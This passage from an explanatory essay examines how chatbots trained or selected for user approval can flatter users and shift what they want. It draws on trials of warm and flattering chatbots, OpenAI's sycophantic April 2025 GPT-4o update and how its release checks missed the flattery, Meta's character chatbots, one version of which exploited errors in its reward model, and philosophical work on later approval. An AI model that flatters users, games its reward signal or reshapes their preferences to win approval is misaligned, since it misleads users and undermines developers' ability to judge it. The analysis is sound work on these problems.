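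Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose over the month with all versions, somewhat more steeply with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, so part of it may have been a reaction to losing access when the study ended. People who had talked to the warm versions also finished the month nearly 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

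Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions, and sorting people by whether two measures rise or fall will put some in each of the four groups even if the changes are random. Comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern.

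The relationship-seeking versions increased participants' attachment but had no detectable effect, good or bad, on their emotional or social health.

Companies that choose between chatbots by counting approval could reach different conclusions depending on which kind of approval they count. Ratings of the warm chatbot fell over the month, which would count against it. But people's wish for AI company grew, and if they act on it, return visits would count in the chatbot's favour. That growing wish is also one of the better candidates for a preference shift caused by a chatbot, along with the shift away from human company that Shi and colleagues found.

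Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar for flattery in their three-week trial, which assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People still preferred to ask friends and family for personal advice, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot also ended up less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 points against 5.70, though they spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers think the chatbot made people feel so well understood that their friends compared poorly. If so, a system can win approval by making people expect more from their friends and family.

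### From judgements to values

Cheng and colleagues measured people's views and ratings soon after the reply or conversation. Someone who feels entirely in the right after talking to a chatbot may feel differently the next morning, or may hear the other side of the story and apologise. In addition, the chatbot mainly changed people's beliefs about past events. Willingness to apologise is closer to a preference, but a person may be unwilling to apologise because they now think their friend was to blame, even if they value the friendship as much as ever.

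The longer trials found changes in who people wanted to talk to, but few signs of deeper change. After three weeks, participants who used the flattering chatbot were no less willing to admit that their views might be wrong than those who used the neutral one, and they did not rate themselves more favourably relative to the average person. Three weeks of short conversations may be too little to change a person's values, and neither trial followed people for long after the conversations stopped.

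None of these teams reported asking participants whether they were glad to have changed. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people would use the chatbot again, but someone might say yes without realising that it had changed their mind about the quarrel. An experiment could show people the disapproving reply afterwards and ask them to rate the flattering one again. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them over several conversations. This could show whether someone who accepted Claude's verdict that a partner was toxic still agrees a year later, and what they now think about letting a chatbot decide.

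## What happened when companies trained chatbots on users' ratings?

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Meta later found that similar signals were unsuitable as direct training targets for its character chatbots. Both companies still use user approval to help decide which versions to release.

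### The April 2025 update

The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

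Changes that look harmless separately can together reward flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while users' clicks score them at 5 and 8. The honest reply has the higher total as long as clicks make up less than 40% of the score. Three changes that each shift 15% of the weight to clicks would each pass if tested alone, but together they would raise clicks to 45% of the score and give the flattering reply the higher total.

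The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It is unclear how much of this came from training on users' ratings. OpenAI described its assessment as early and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

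### How the tests missed the flattery

The fault got past OpenAI's checks in several steps:

1. OpenAI's engineers tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial.
2. They ran the combined model on standard sets of questions, including tests of its behaviour. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.
3. They tried several candidates on a small share of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.
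4. Some of the experts who try each model by hand said that HH felt slightly off.
5. OpenAI's managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and they released HH.

The user trial in step 3 was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured nearly what the training had rewarded. Daily return and side-by-side choices are slightly different measures, but experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery can raise those too.

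The expert testers applied a different standard, OpenAI's written principles for its models, which discourage sycophancy. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

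OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. By Sunday many users had complained publicly, and it was clear that something was wrong. One had mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. This user knew the idea was bad, but someone with a real business plan doesn't already know what an honest answer would be, and may well give the same reply a thumbs up.

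OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, from March. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March one. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. Cases collected by reporters can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or whether training on clicks contributed.

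OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery. However, long-term satisfaction is still approval, and training for it can reward a chatbot for becoming a habit, as with recommender systems.

In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI offered a more promising remedy. It committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when user trials looked good. It did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

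### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. Paying customers sent so many requests for GPT-4o's return that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman told Platformer that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout", but that only a very small percentage of people had parasocial (one-sided) relationships with a model.

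On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold. The company went ahead, though developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people. Newer models were also the default, so the low share doesn't show that few people valued GPT-4o.

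One explanation for the protests is that GPT-4o made users attached to it. OpenAI chose between versions partly by how many people came back, and GPT-4o was quick to validate users. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots increased people's attachment without detectable benefit to them. If GPT-4o had the same effect, the campaign to save it was approval that it had produced.

The other explanation is that GPT-4o did its users some good that outsiders undervalued. Users told OpenAI that they preferred its warmth and needed time to move work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model. A novelist who has spent a year learning to work with one model loses something when it disappears. A chatbot's company can also comfort a lonely person, even if it looks worthless to everyone else. OpenAI's managers had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome the upgrade. When Platformer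 asked Altman whether he had felt any grief, he said "not an ounce".

People protest when they lose a good friend and also when they can't get cigarettes, so the protests don't favour either explanation. Better evidence would have to come from something other than the wish to have GPT-4o back:

- OpenAI could have withdrawn the model from a random half of its users some months before the rest, and then compared the two groups' friendships, mood and work. If GPT-4o did people good, those who lost it should be worse off on average. If they were merely attached, they should do just as well once the initial distress had passed.
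- It could have given newcomers a month with either GPT-4o or GPT-5 and then let everyone choose. If each group preferred the model it already had, much of the preference would come from exposure. If both groups preferred GPT-4o, its appeal would not depend on a long attachment, although it could still depend on flattery.
- For creative work, users and independent editors could have compared the two models' writing without knowing which was which.

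OpenAI's announcements report no such comparison. The available evidence is only loosely relevant. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but most people who missed GPT-4o may not have had such problems. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Each explanation of the protests probably applies to some people.

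OpenAI says the campaign also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer a friendlier personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If GPT-4o had changed what its users wanted from a chatbot, those users carried the change into the design of later models, even though no training algorithm had rewarded GPT-4o for causing it.

### Meta's character chatbots

Meta tried to raise engagement more deliberately. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of time periods in which a user engages at all, and depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engage at least once.

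Neither figure shows how a training algorithm should improve a particular reply, so the researchers trained other models as substitutes. The main one predicted which of two replies would be more engaging to trained annotators. Others predicted whether real users would, for example, give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

The predictions of thumbs up and of continued chat agreed fairly well with the main model. Nie and colleagues nevertheless found them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

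- Users often give no thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, but do so when they get the final answer. A chatbot trained on these clicks would learn to write long answers without asking first.
- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. The researchers link this to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it also resembles the goodbyes that Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to repeat.
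- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities such as romantic role play and making images. A model can therefore predict ratings by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
- The predictions depended too much on whether the user already sounded satisfied earlier in the conversation.

These problems come from when and where people click, so they would exist even if chatbots had no influence on what people want. Meta ended up using the two predictions only as additional scores for ranking replies. For each prompt, a model writes several replies, and the highest-scoring one becomes an example for the chatbot to imitate if its score is high enough. Users' clicks therefore still affect training, but the chatbot imitates replies a model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning could keep pushing it towards whatever raises the score.

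Training pushed the twelfth version too far. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried the new version, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Its emoji use had also jumped. The researchers concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the first reward model, and decided to keep such win rates below 65% in future.

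The other seven versions released after the public launch in July 2024 all raised engagement in week-long randomised tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the increase probably came from serving people better. Before and around the launch, for example, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Other changes are harder to judge, such as adding images that users had not asked for, which the researchers call the main reason for a further 2.1% gain in breadth.

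Engagement remained the goal. Nie and colleagues count the twelfth version as a failure because people used it less, so a version that made users lonelier and more dependent could have counted as a success. They published no measure of whether users were better off. A week is also much shorter than the four weeks over which Kirk and colleagues saw attachment grow.

### Where the agreement comes from

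OpenAI attributed its chatbot's flattery mainly to the combination of reward signals. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured three possible sources of inappropriate agreement. They use this term for cases where a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched the majority of human graders in 275 of 299 cases.

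They began with three sets of human judgements of the kind developers use for training. The first three columns of figures compare the reply people preferred with the one they rejected. The last column gives the gap for claims about morality or relationships in which the user was wrong.

| Collection and judges | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap | Gap when the user was wrong |
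|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: real users voting on replies | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often appears where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the theory that human ratings always teach chatbots to flatter. But Chatbot Arena has by far the strongest preference for agreement in the last column, and it is the collection most like a thumbs-up button because its voters are members of the public judging answers to their own questions. The researchers did not train a model on these collections, so they can't say how much flattery each would produce.

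Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that grades replies according to written criteria. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had a model write one set of criteria that favoured it and another that favoured its opposite. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set. After 1,000 steps, models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favour the opposites. The gap grew steadily during training. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. A company that stops using clicks can therefore still train a chatbot to flatter, though in this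 test the effect was modest.

Personalisation had the largest effect. The researchers gave 14 models messages from fictional users, designed to draw agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and the correct profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

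Some chatbots start telling a user what they want to hear once given a description of that user, without further training on the user's approval. The effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary use, since real profiles are often incomplete and few messages are written to invite flattery. OpenAI had already noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, yet more personalisation was among the first remedies it proposed.

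### Should a chatbot learn each person's preferences?

There is still a good case for personalisation. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooled ratings train a chatbot for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, training on their combined ratings favours directness for everyone. The raters are also mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. On the LaMP benchmark, personalised models did 15–30% better than non-personalised ones.

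Gârbacea concedes that a system which learns someone's preferences in detail might gradually shift them in commercially or politically useful directions. Gârbacea calls this "preference laundering", because the system's objectives would come to look like the user's own wishes, and also warns of lock-in, where a chatbot satisfies people's current preferences so well that they never meet the challenges that might have changed them.

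The proposed solution is to limit personalisation. A chatbot could adapt its tone, format and level of detail to each user, but facts and safety rules would be the same for everyone. Personalisation on topics involving values would require safeguards. Users could inspect, correct and delete what the system had learned about them.

These limits are sensible, but the first would be hard to keep. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile can affect whether a chatbot corrects a mistaken claim at all, so a developer can't assume it will affect only style. Letting users inspect their profiles would do little against preference laundering, because users whose preferences had shifted would find their profiles accurate.

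Gârbacea replies to critics that pooled training also manipulates people, by pushing everyone towards the same norms. Pooled training may well influence people, but it would be harder for a chatbot that knows nothing about its users to pick out the susceptible ones, which the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues was able to do.

### What companies say about using these signals

In August 2025, OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. But in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In November, a spokesperson confirmed to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI still tracked return visits.

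In December 2025, Altman urged staff to make "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. Tangermann takes this to mean pursuing engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. The phrase is vaguer than that, since a company could also use such signals to detect flattery. But Altman also wanted OpenAI's models at the top of LM Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Its users' votes strongly favoured agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

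In March 2026, Nie and colleagues called the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question and encouraged others to work on it.

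## Does a person's later approval show that a change was good?

Later approval is some evidence that a change was good, but it is much weaker evidence if people would have approved even had the change been bad. This applies to endorsement too, although endorsement is more considered than a click or a rating.

### Why hindsight deserves some trust

A person's later approval can be better informed than her earlier reluctance, because before the change she was partly guessing what it would be like. Someone who has never eaten kimchi can't judge it very well, and if she comes to love it after a few meals, it would be odd to let her original reluctance decide whether she should have tried it. Similarly, a pupil who once hated reading can compare life with and without books, and a patient who resisted therapy for a phobia knows afterwards what it is like to live without the fear.

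There is also a political reason to take people at their word. Anyone allowed to dismiss a sincere judgement because it was influenced can dismiss almost any judgement, since nobody forms tastes and values alone. A government or company with that power could override people whenever it disliked what they wanted.

*Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes the philosopher L. A. Paul's definitions of two ways an experience can transform a person. An epistemic transformation teaches someone something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience. A personal transformation changes her point of view enough to substantially revise her core preferences. New knowledge is a reason to trust her later judgement, but new core preferences are a reason for caution, because she may now be judging by a different standard. Many experiences, such as becoming a parent,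 bring both, and she may not know how much of her approval comes from each.

### How much approval is worth

If a change would leave people pleased with it whether it was good or bad, we can't tell from their approval which it was. Most changes don't guarantee approval in this way, so the strength of approval as evidence depends on how much more often people approve of good changes than of bad ones.

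The invented figures below compare ordinary changes with changes caused by a system that training has selected for winning approval. They start from 100 good changes and 100 bad ones.

| | Ordinary changes | Changes by a system selected for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes that people approve of | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Bad changes that people approve of | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Chance that a change is good if the person approves | 80% | 51% |
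| Chance that a change is good if the person disapproves | 20% | 33% |

The 51% is the 95 good changes that people approve of divided by all 185 changes they approve of. Approval of an ordinary change multiplies the odds that it is good by 80/20, or 4. Approval of a change made by the selected system multiplies those odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06.

In the right-hand column, approval is still slight evidence that a change was good, since it raises the chance from 50% to 51%. It would count against a change only if people approved of bad changes more often than good ones. Disapproval is stronger evidence, lowering the chance that a change was good from 50% to 33%. The developer of a system that is very good at pleasing people should therefore pay close attention to the few it fails to please.

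The calculation assumes that good and bad changes are equally common in both columns, but selection can alter that too. Suppose a developer took the 200 ordinary changes and kept only the 100 that people approved of. Users would approve of all 100, so their approval would provide no further information, yet 80% of the changes would be good. Selection does more damage if it searches widely and finds harmful changes that people rarely meet in ordinary life but readily approve of. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated ratings, the chatbots began producing harmful replies of this kind within a few rounds, though these were mostly flattery and lies. It is unknown how often such a search would find harmful changes to real people's preferences, so the 51% is an illustration, not an estimate.

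Having more users doesn't solve the problem either. With a million users, a company could easily tell whether 95% or 90% of them approved of a change. But to learn that 95% is typical of good changes and 90% of bad ones, it would first have to sort some changes into good and bad without relying on approval.

Some good changes make people harder to please. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so the finished book would meet her present standards but not her new ones, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her old standards and wish she had. Her regret at having written the book would come partly from better judgement. Training a system for approval would give it an incentive to avoid raising people's standards in this way.

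### Better off, as judged by themselves

Economists and lawyers faced a similar problem when they began to study nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan but allowing them to leave. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017) argues in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this standard works well when people already know what they want. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so he is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and frightening pictures on cigarette packets help him quit. Both men wanted the result beforehand and are happy with it afterwards.

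Mary's case is harder. Her health plan is cheap but covers less than the alternatives. She was enrolled in it automatically, prefers it and has no interest in switching. Had she been enrolled in the expensive plan, she would have preferred that one. Sunstein accepts that her approval doesn't show which plan to give her, and thinks someone has to ask more directly which would be better for her. He also suggests finding out which plan informed people pick when they have to choose one themselves.

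He still thinks later approval is useful because it rules some options out. Suppose a company rearranges its cafeteria so that Gretchen, who used to enjoy high-calorie meals, now picks salad. If she disliked the salad, the arrangement would fail the standard. This defence is sensible for a cafeteria because a cafeteria has only modest power over what people like. The more easily a system can make people content with whatever it gives them, the fewer options their approval rules out.

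The people judging may also be badly informed. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, therefore takes the standard to be what people would say afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no irrational habits of thought. This test would catch a chatbot that won approval by lying, but not one that had changed what a user valued, because a perfectly informed person can still judge by the new values.

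Pettigrew adds that we should ask whether people are glad they were nudged, as well as whether they are glad of their choice. Someone might like the outcome but resent the interference. A chatbot company could ask its users both questions, provided the users knew they had been influenced.

### When the choice creates the judge

Paul and Sunstein raised a more basic objection in 2019. Pettigrew explains it with a man who prefers not to have children, but who would come to love an adopted child so much that he would prefer being a parent. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad of it afterwards, so the nudge passes the test. Yet it pushed him towards something he did not want and relied on changing his preferences. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the standard may give no single answer for such life-changing choices, because people might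 be happy either way. They think directly comparing people's welfare might show which choice is better, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

People reason similarly about their own choices when they say "I'll be glad I did it". That is a decent reason to go for a run on a cold evening, but Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which it is a terrible one. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She should wait, even though if she became pregnant now, she would love her child, would not exchange that child for any other, and would be glad of her choice.

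Deborah's later gladness comes from her attachment to a particular child who would not otherwise have existed. It is neither foolish nor insincere, and nobody has deceived or manipulated her. So later approval can fail to show that a choice was right, even when the judge is trustworthy and no self-serving system is involved.

Requiring approval both before and after a change would protect the man who doesn't want children, but Pettigrew shows that a change can meet this requirement and still leave someone worse off. Another man slightly prefers becoming a parent to staying childless and expects to be happy either way. In fact, parenthood would make him value his whole life much less, though he would still prefer it to being childless. He would approve at both times, but he would have been better off without the child.

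Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves with different values, on whose behalf the present self chooses. Each self assigns a value to a possible life, and the chooser takes a weighted average. In Pettigrew's figures, the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter:

| | Man who would come to love parenthood | Man whom parenthood would make unhappy |
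|---|---|---|
| Value of parenthood to him now | 8 | 128 |
| Value of parenthood to him after adopting | 128 | 12 |
| Weighted value of parenthood | 38 | 99 |
| Value of staying childless, now and later | 12 | 120 |

The method recommends adoption for the first man and recommends against it for the second. On this proposal, a nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted values favour it both before and after it happens.

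The second result seems right. The first is less comfortable, because Pettigrew had introduced this man as someone the government should not nudge, and with these figures the new test allows the nudge. The future self's score of 128 is so high that adoption would come out ahead even if that self had only slightly more than one thirtieth of the weight. A system that could make people extremely enthusiastic about their new lives would therefore pass the test easily, much as a system trained on real-time reward gains by creating a self who gives high scores.

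Pettigrew allows the chooser to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and little weight to one they barely recognise as themselves. With the scores in Carroll and colleagues' example, the weighted average would favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist only if converted Bob had more than 55% of the weight, and original Bob could refuse to give him that much.

But the difficulty then lies in choosing the weights. Pettigrew points out that many people have never decided how much their future selves should count, even when they save for a pension. An AI system might influence that decision too, for example by encouraging a user to think of a very different future self as the "real" one.

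### How the preference came about

Another approach is to look at what caused the new preference. A hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable as a model for adaptive preferences, which are wants that have adjusted to what is available. In the title chapter, he asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a just society if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, who says he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them.

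The fox in the fable wrongly believes the grapes are sour. In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton considers a fox who doesn't make this mistake and simply stops wanting grapes. This fox's wants match the world perfectly, yet he would still have been better off with the grapes. Holton adds that if wants can adapt without limit, any action will satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying people's wants can't be used to choose between actions.

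Adapting one's preferences to what is possible is not always bad. A Stoic or Buddhist may deliberately learn to want only what is possible, and a runner who loses a leg may come to love swimming. Elster objects to changes that a blind psychological mechanism produces without the person's awareness. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn 2011) develops this objection, arguing that covert influence undermines autonomy because the person has not decided on the preference for herself. Influence is covert if its explanation is necessarily hidden from the person.

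Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed this way. Someone might discover the real cause of her preference for a certain ice cream and still prefer it. Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing, and uses the person's own appraisal to separate them from the bad ones. He would now say explicitly that the person should reflect on how the preference was formed as well as on its object.

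This is an improvement on asking users whether they are satisfied. Suppose the system in the earlier calculation had to explain to people how it had changed them. If half of those who approved of a bad change then withdrew their approval, the approval rate for bad changes would fall from 90% to 45%. If the rate for good changes stayed at 95%, a person's approval would raise the probability that a change was good from 50% to 68%, compared with 51% before. But the person reflecting has already been changed. Converted Bob might read a full account of how a recommender converted him and be grateful to it. Experiments would be needed to find out whether such explanations separate good changes from bad ones in practice.

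A convert who endorses values instilled under coercion presents the same evidential problem. At the end of Orwell's *1984*, which Sunstein quotes as a warning about later approval, Winston Smith loves Big Brother, but only after the state has tortured him. His love may be sincere, but it is almost no evidence of Big Brother's merits, because his captors would have continued until they got it. Observers know to discount it because they can see the prison and know what the captors wanted. A recommender or chatbot could produce equally uninformative approval without a captor, a doctrine or any intention to convert anyone. It might move different users towards quite different values, keeping whatever pleased each of them, and they could leave at any time. The absence of force matters a great deal morally, since torturing someone is wrong even if it leaves him with better values, but it also gives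 users and observers fewer obvious reasons to question the endorsement.

### Changes that people work towards

The discussion so far has treated the earlier and later selves almost as two people, but many changes are more gradual than that. As Thomason explains in a review of Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration*, people who become parents usually first imagine having children, spend time with other people's and learn what they can, often with doubts and interruptions. The decision to have a child is one moment in this longer process.

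In the chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks how a person can be responsible for acquiring new values. If the new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about. If they don't, something other than her has caused the change. Callard answers that the self she is trying to become can guide the process. She models herself on that self and gradually becomes it.

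In a video on Aeon, Callard gives the example of someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. He can't yet value it as a music lover does, but he suspects he is missing something in it. He knows that his reasons for trying are incomplete versions of the ones he expects to grasp later. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic."

When this listener eventually loves a Schubert quartet, his approval is stronger evidence that the change was good than it would be if a streaming service had shifted his taste without his noticing. His earlier self wanted the change and had some idea of what success would be. He could also have given up after a few dull months, as many people do, so his approval was not guaranteed. Alice also had an aspiration of this kind, to eat better, but her assistant helped her lose it.

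However, aspiration can't be a requirement for every good change. People come to love subjects they took only because another class was full, and many parents did not plan their first child. Aspiration also doesn't fully protect people from influence, because a system can affect what they aspire to. If a feed persuaded a teenager to dream of internet fame and then helped him pursue it, its operator could cite his months of willing effort. That effort would show that he took part in the later change, but not much about how he came to want it.

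### One model, two stories

Bob's story and Diana's are mathematically identical, so we can't tell from people's scores alone which self to believe. Carroll and colleagues use this to argue against any general formula. Suppose that original Bob and energised Diana are the right judges. A system that might meet either of them will then get one case wrong, whichever self its formula favours. Favouring the original self protects Bob but leaves Diana on the sofa, while favouring the changed self gets Diana moving but converts Bob.

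Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on the model leaving out things that matter, such as whether the theories are true and whether exercise is healthy. But they doubt that developers could include everything relevant. Developers would have to identify it all and get people to express its importance accurately in their scores. People with very different problems could still give the same scores, especially since one person's +100 need not mean the same as another's.

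A designer can choose the better judge in each of two simple stories. But a social media feed affects people's hobbies, travel plans, politics and much else, often in ways nobody has foreseen. Its designer can't examine every change in advance, and a general rule such as "trust the later self" will be wrong for some of them.

Readers who side with original Bob and energised Diana are using knowledge from outside the model. Suppose an observer thinks, before hearing from either person, that getting a tired person to exercise has a 90% chance of being good for them, and that turning someone into a conspiracy theorist has a 5% chance. If a system selected for approval made both changes, with the approval rates used earlier, Diana's approval would raise the 90% to 90.5%, and Bob's would raise the 5% to 5.3%. Almost all the difference between the two verdicts comes from what the observer already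 knew about exercise and conspiracy theories.

That kind of knowledge is easier to get for some changes than for others. Researchers can measure how a poor diet affects someone's health, but they can't determine from those measurements how much she ought to care about it.

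## Can a system be judged by what users wanted before it, or would have wanted without it?

A developer who doesn't want to decide how much people ought to care about their health could judge a system by preferences the system didn't shape. Initial preferences are what a user wanted before dealing with the system. Counterfactual preferences are what the user would have come to want without the system's influence. A system can't alter either of them, so it can't raise its score by inducing the user to approve of it. But it can still change the user, and in some cases making the user miserable would raise its score by both standards.

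### Holding a system to the user's first wishes

The objective based on initial preferences has the same form as real-time reward, except that the person's cognitive state at the start, θ₀, scores every step:

maximise the expected value of Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | θ₀)

Judging a system by what users wanted beforehand would keep original Bob away from conspiracy theories and hold Alice's assistant to her first request. Carroll and colleagues describe how a chatbot developer might apply this standard. The developer asks a user what she wants from the chatbot, learns a reward function from her answers, and trains the chatbot on that fixed function over long simulated conversations.

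Judging a system by what users wanted before it works badly for people whose first wishes were bad for them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man, Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot's reward function is based on what Charlie wanted then, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have begun to question them. The standard could work well for the many people who go into therapy wanting to change, but it can't help someone who doesn't yet see the problem.

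Charlie's case is an example of lock-in, which Gârbacea also fears personalised chatbots could cause. The term comes from debates about whether advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to a single user. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, but later happens to lose interest. He then objects to every theory it shows him, but his objections don't count, so it converts him again. Asking him every few months what he wants might not help, because if the system has kept him converted, he will say he wants more of the same.

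A system can also prevent a person's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person playing Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together. The person cares about delivering finished dishes and not about putting onions in pots, but grows to like whichever task they do. A robot that serves the person's initial preferences has a reason to block their way to the pot, even when one more onion would raise the team's score, because the person might start to like putting onions in pots.

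The standard also depends on when someone records the users' preferences. Alice might ask for one thing the day after a health scare and another during a holiday. A man of thirty may have opened his account at fifteen, so preferences recorded then could be out of date. If a company updates the record every month to avoid this, a system could shift users' preferences slightly each month and always appear to match the latest record.

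### The poet who hates poetry

Lock-in at least leaves people with their initial preferences. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a system can serve someone's initial preferences by destroying those preferences.

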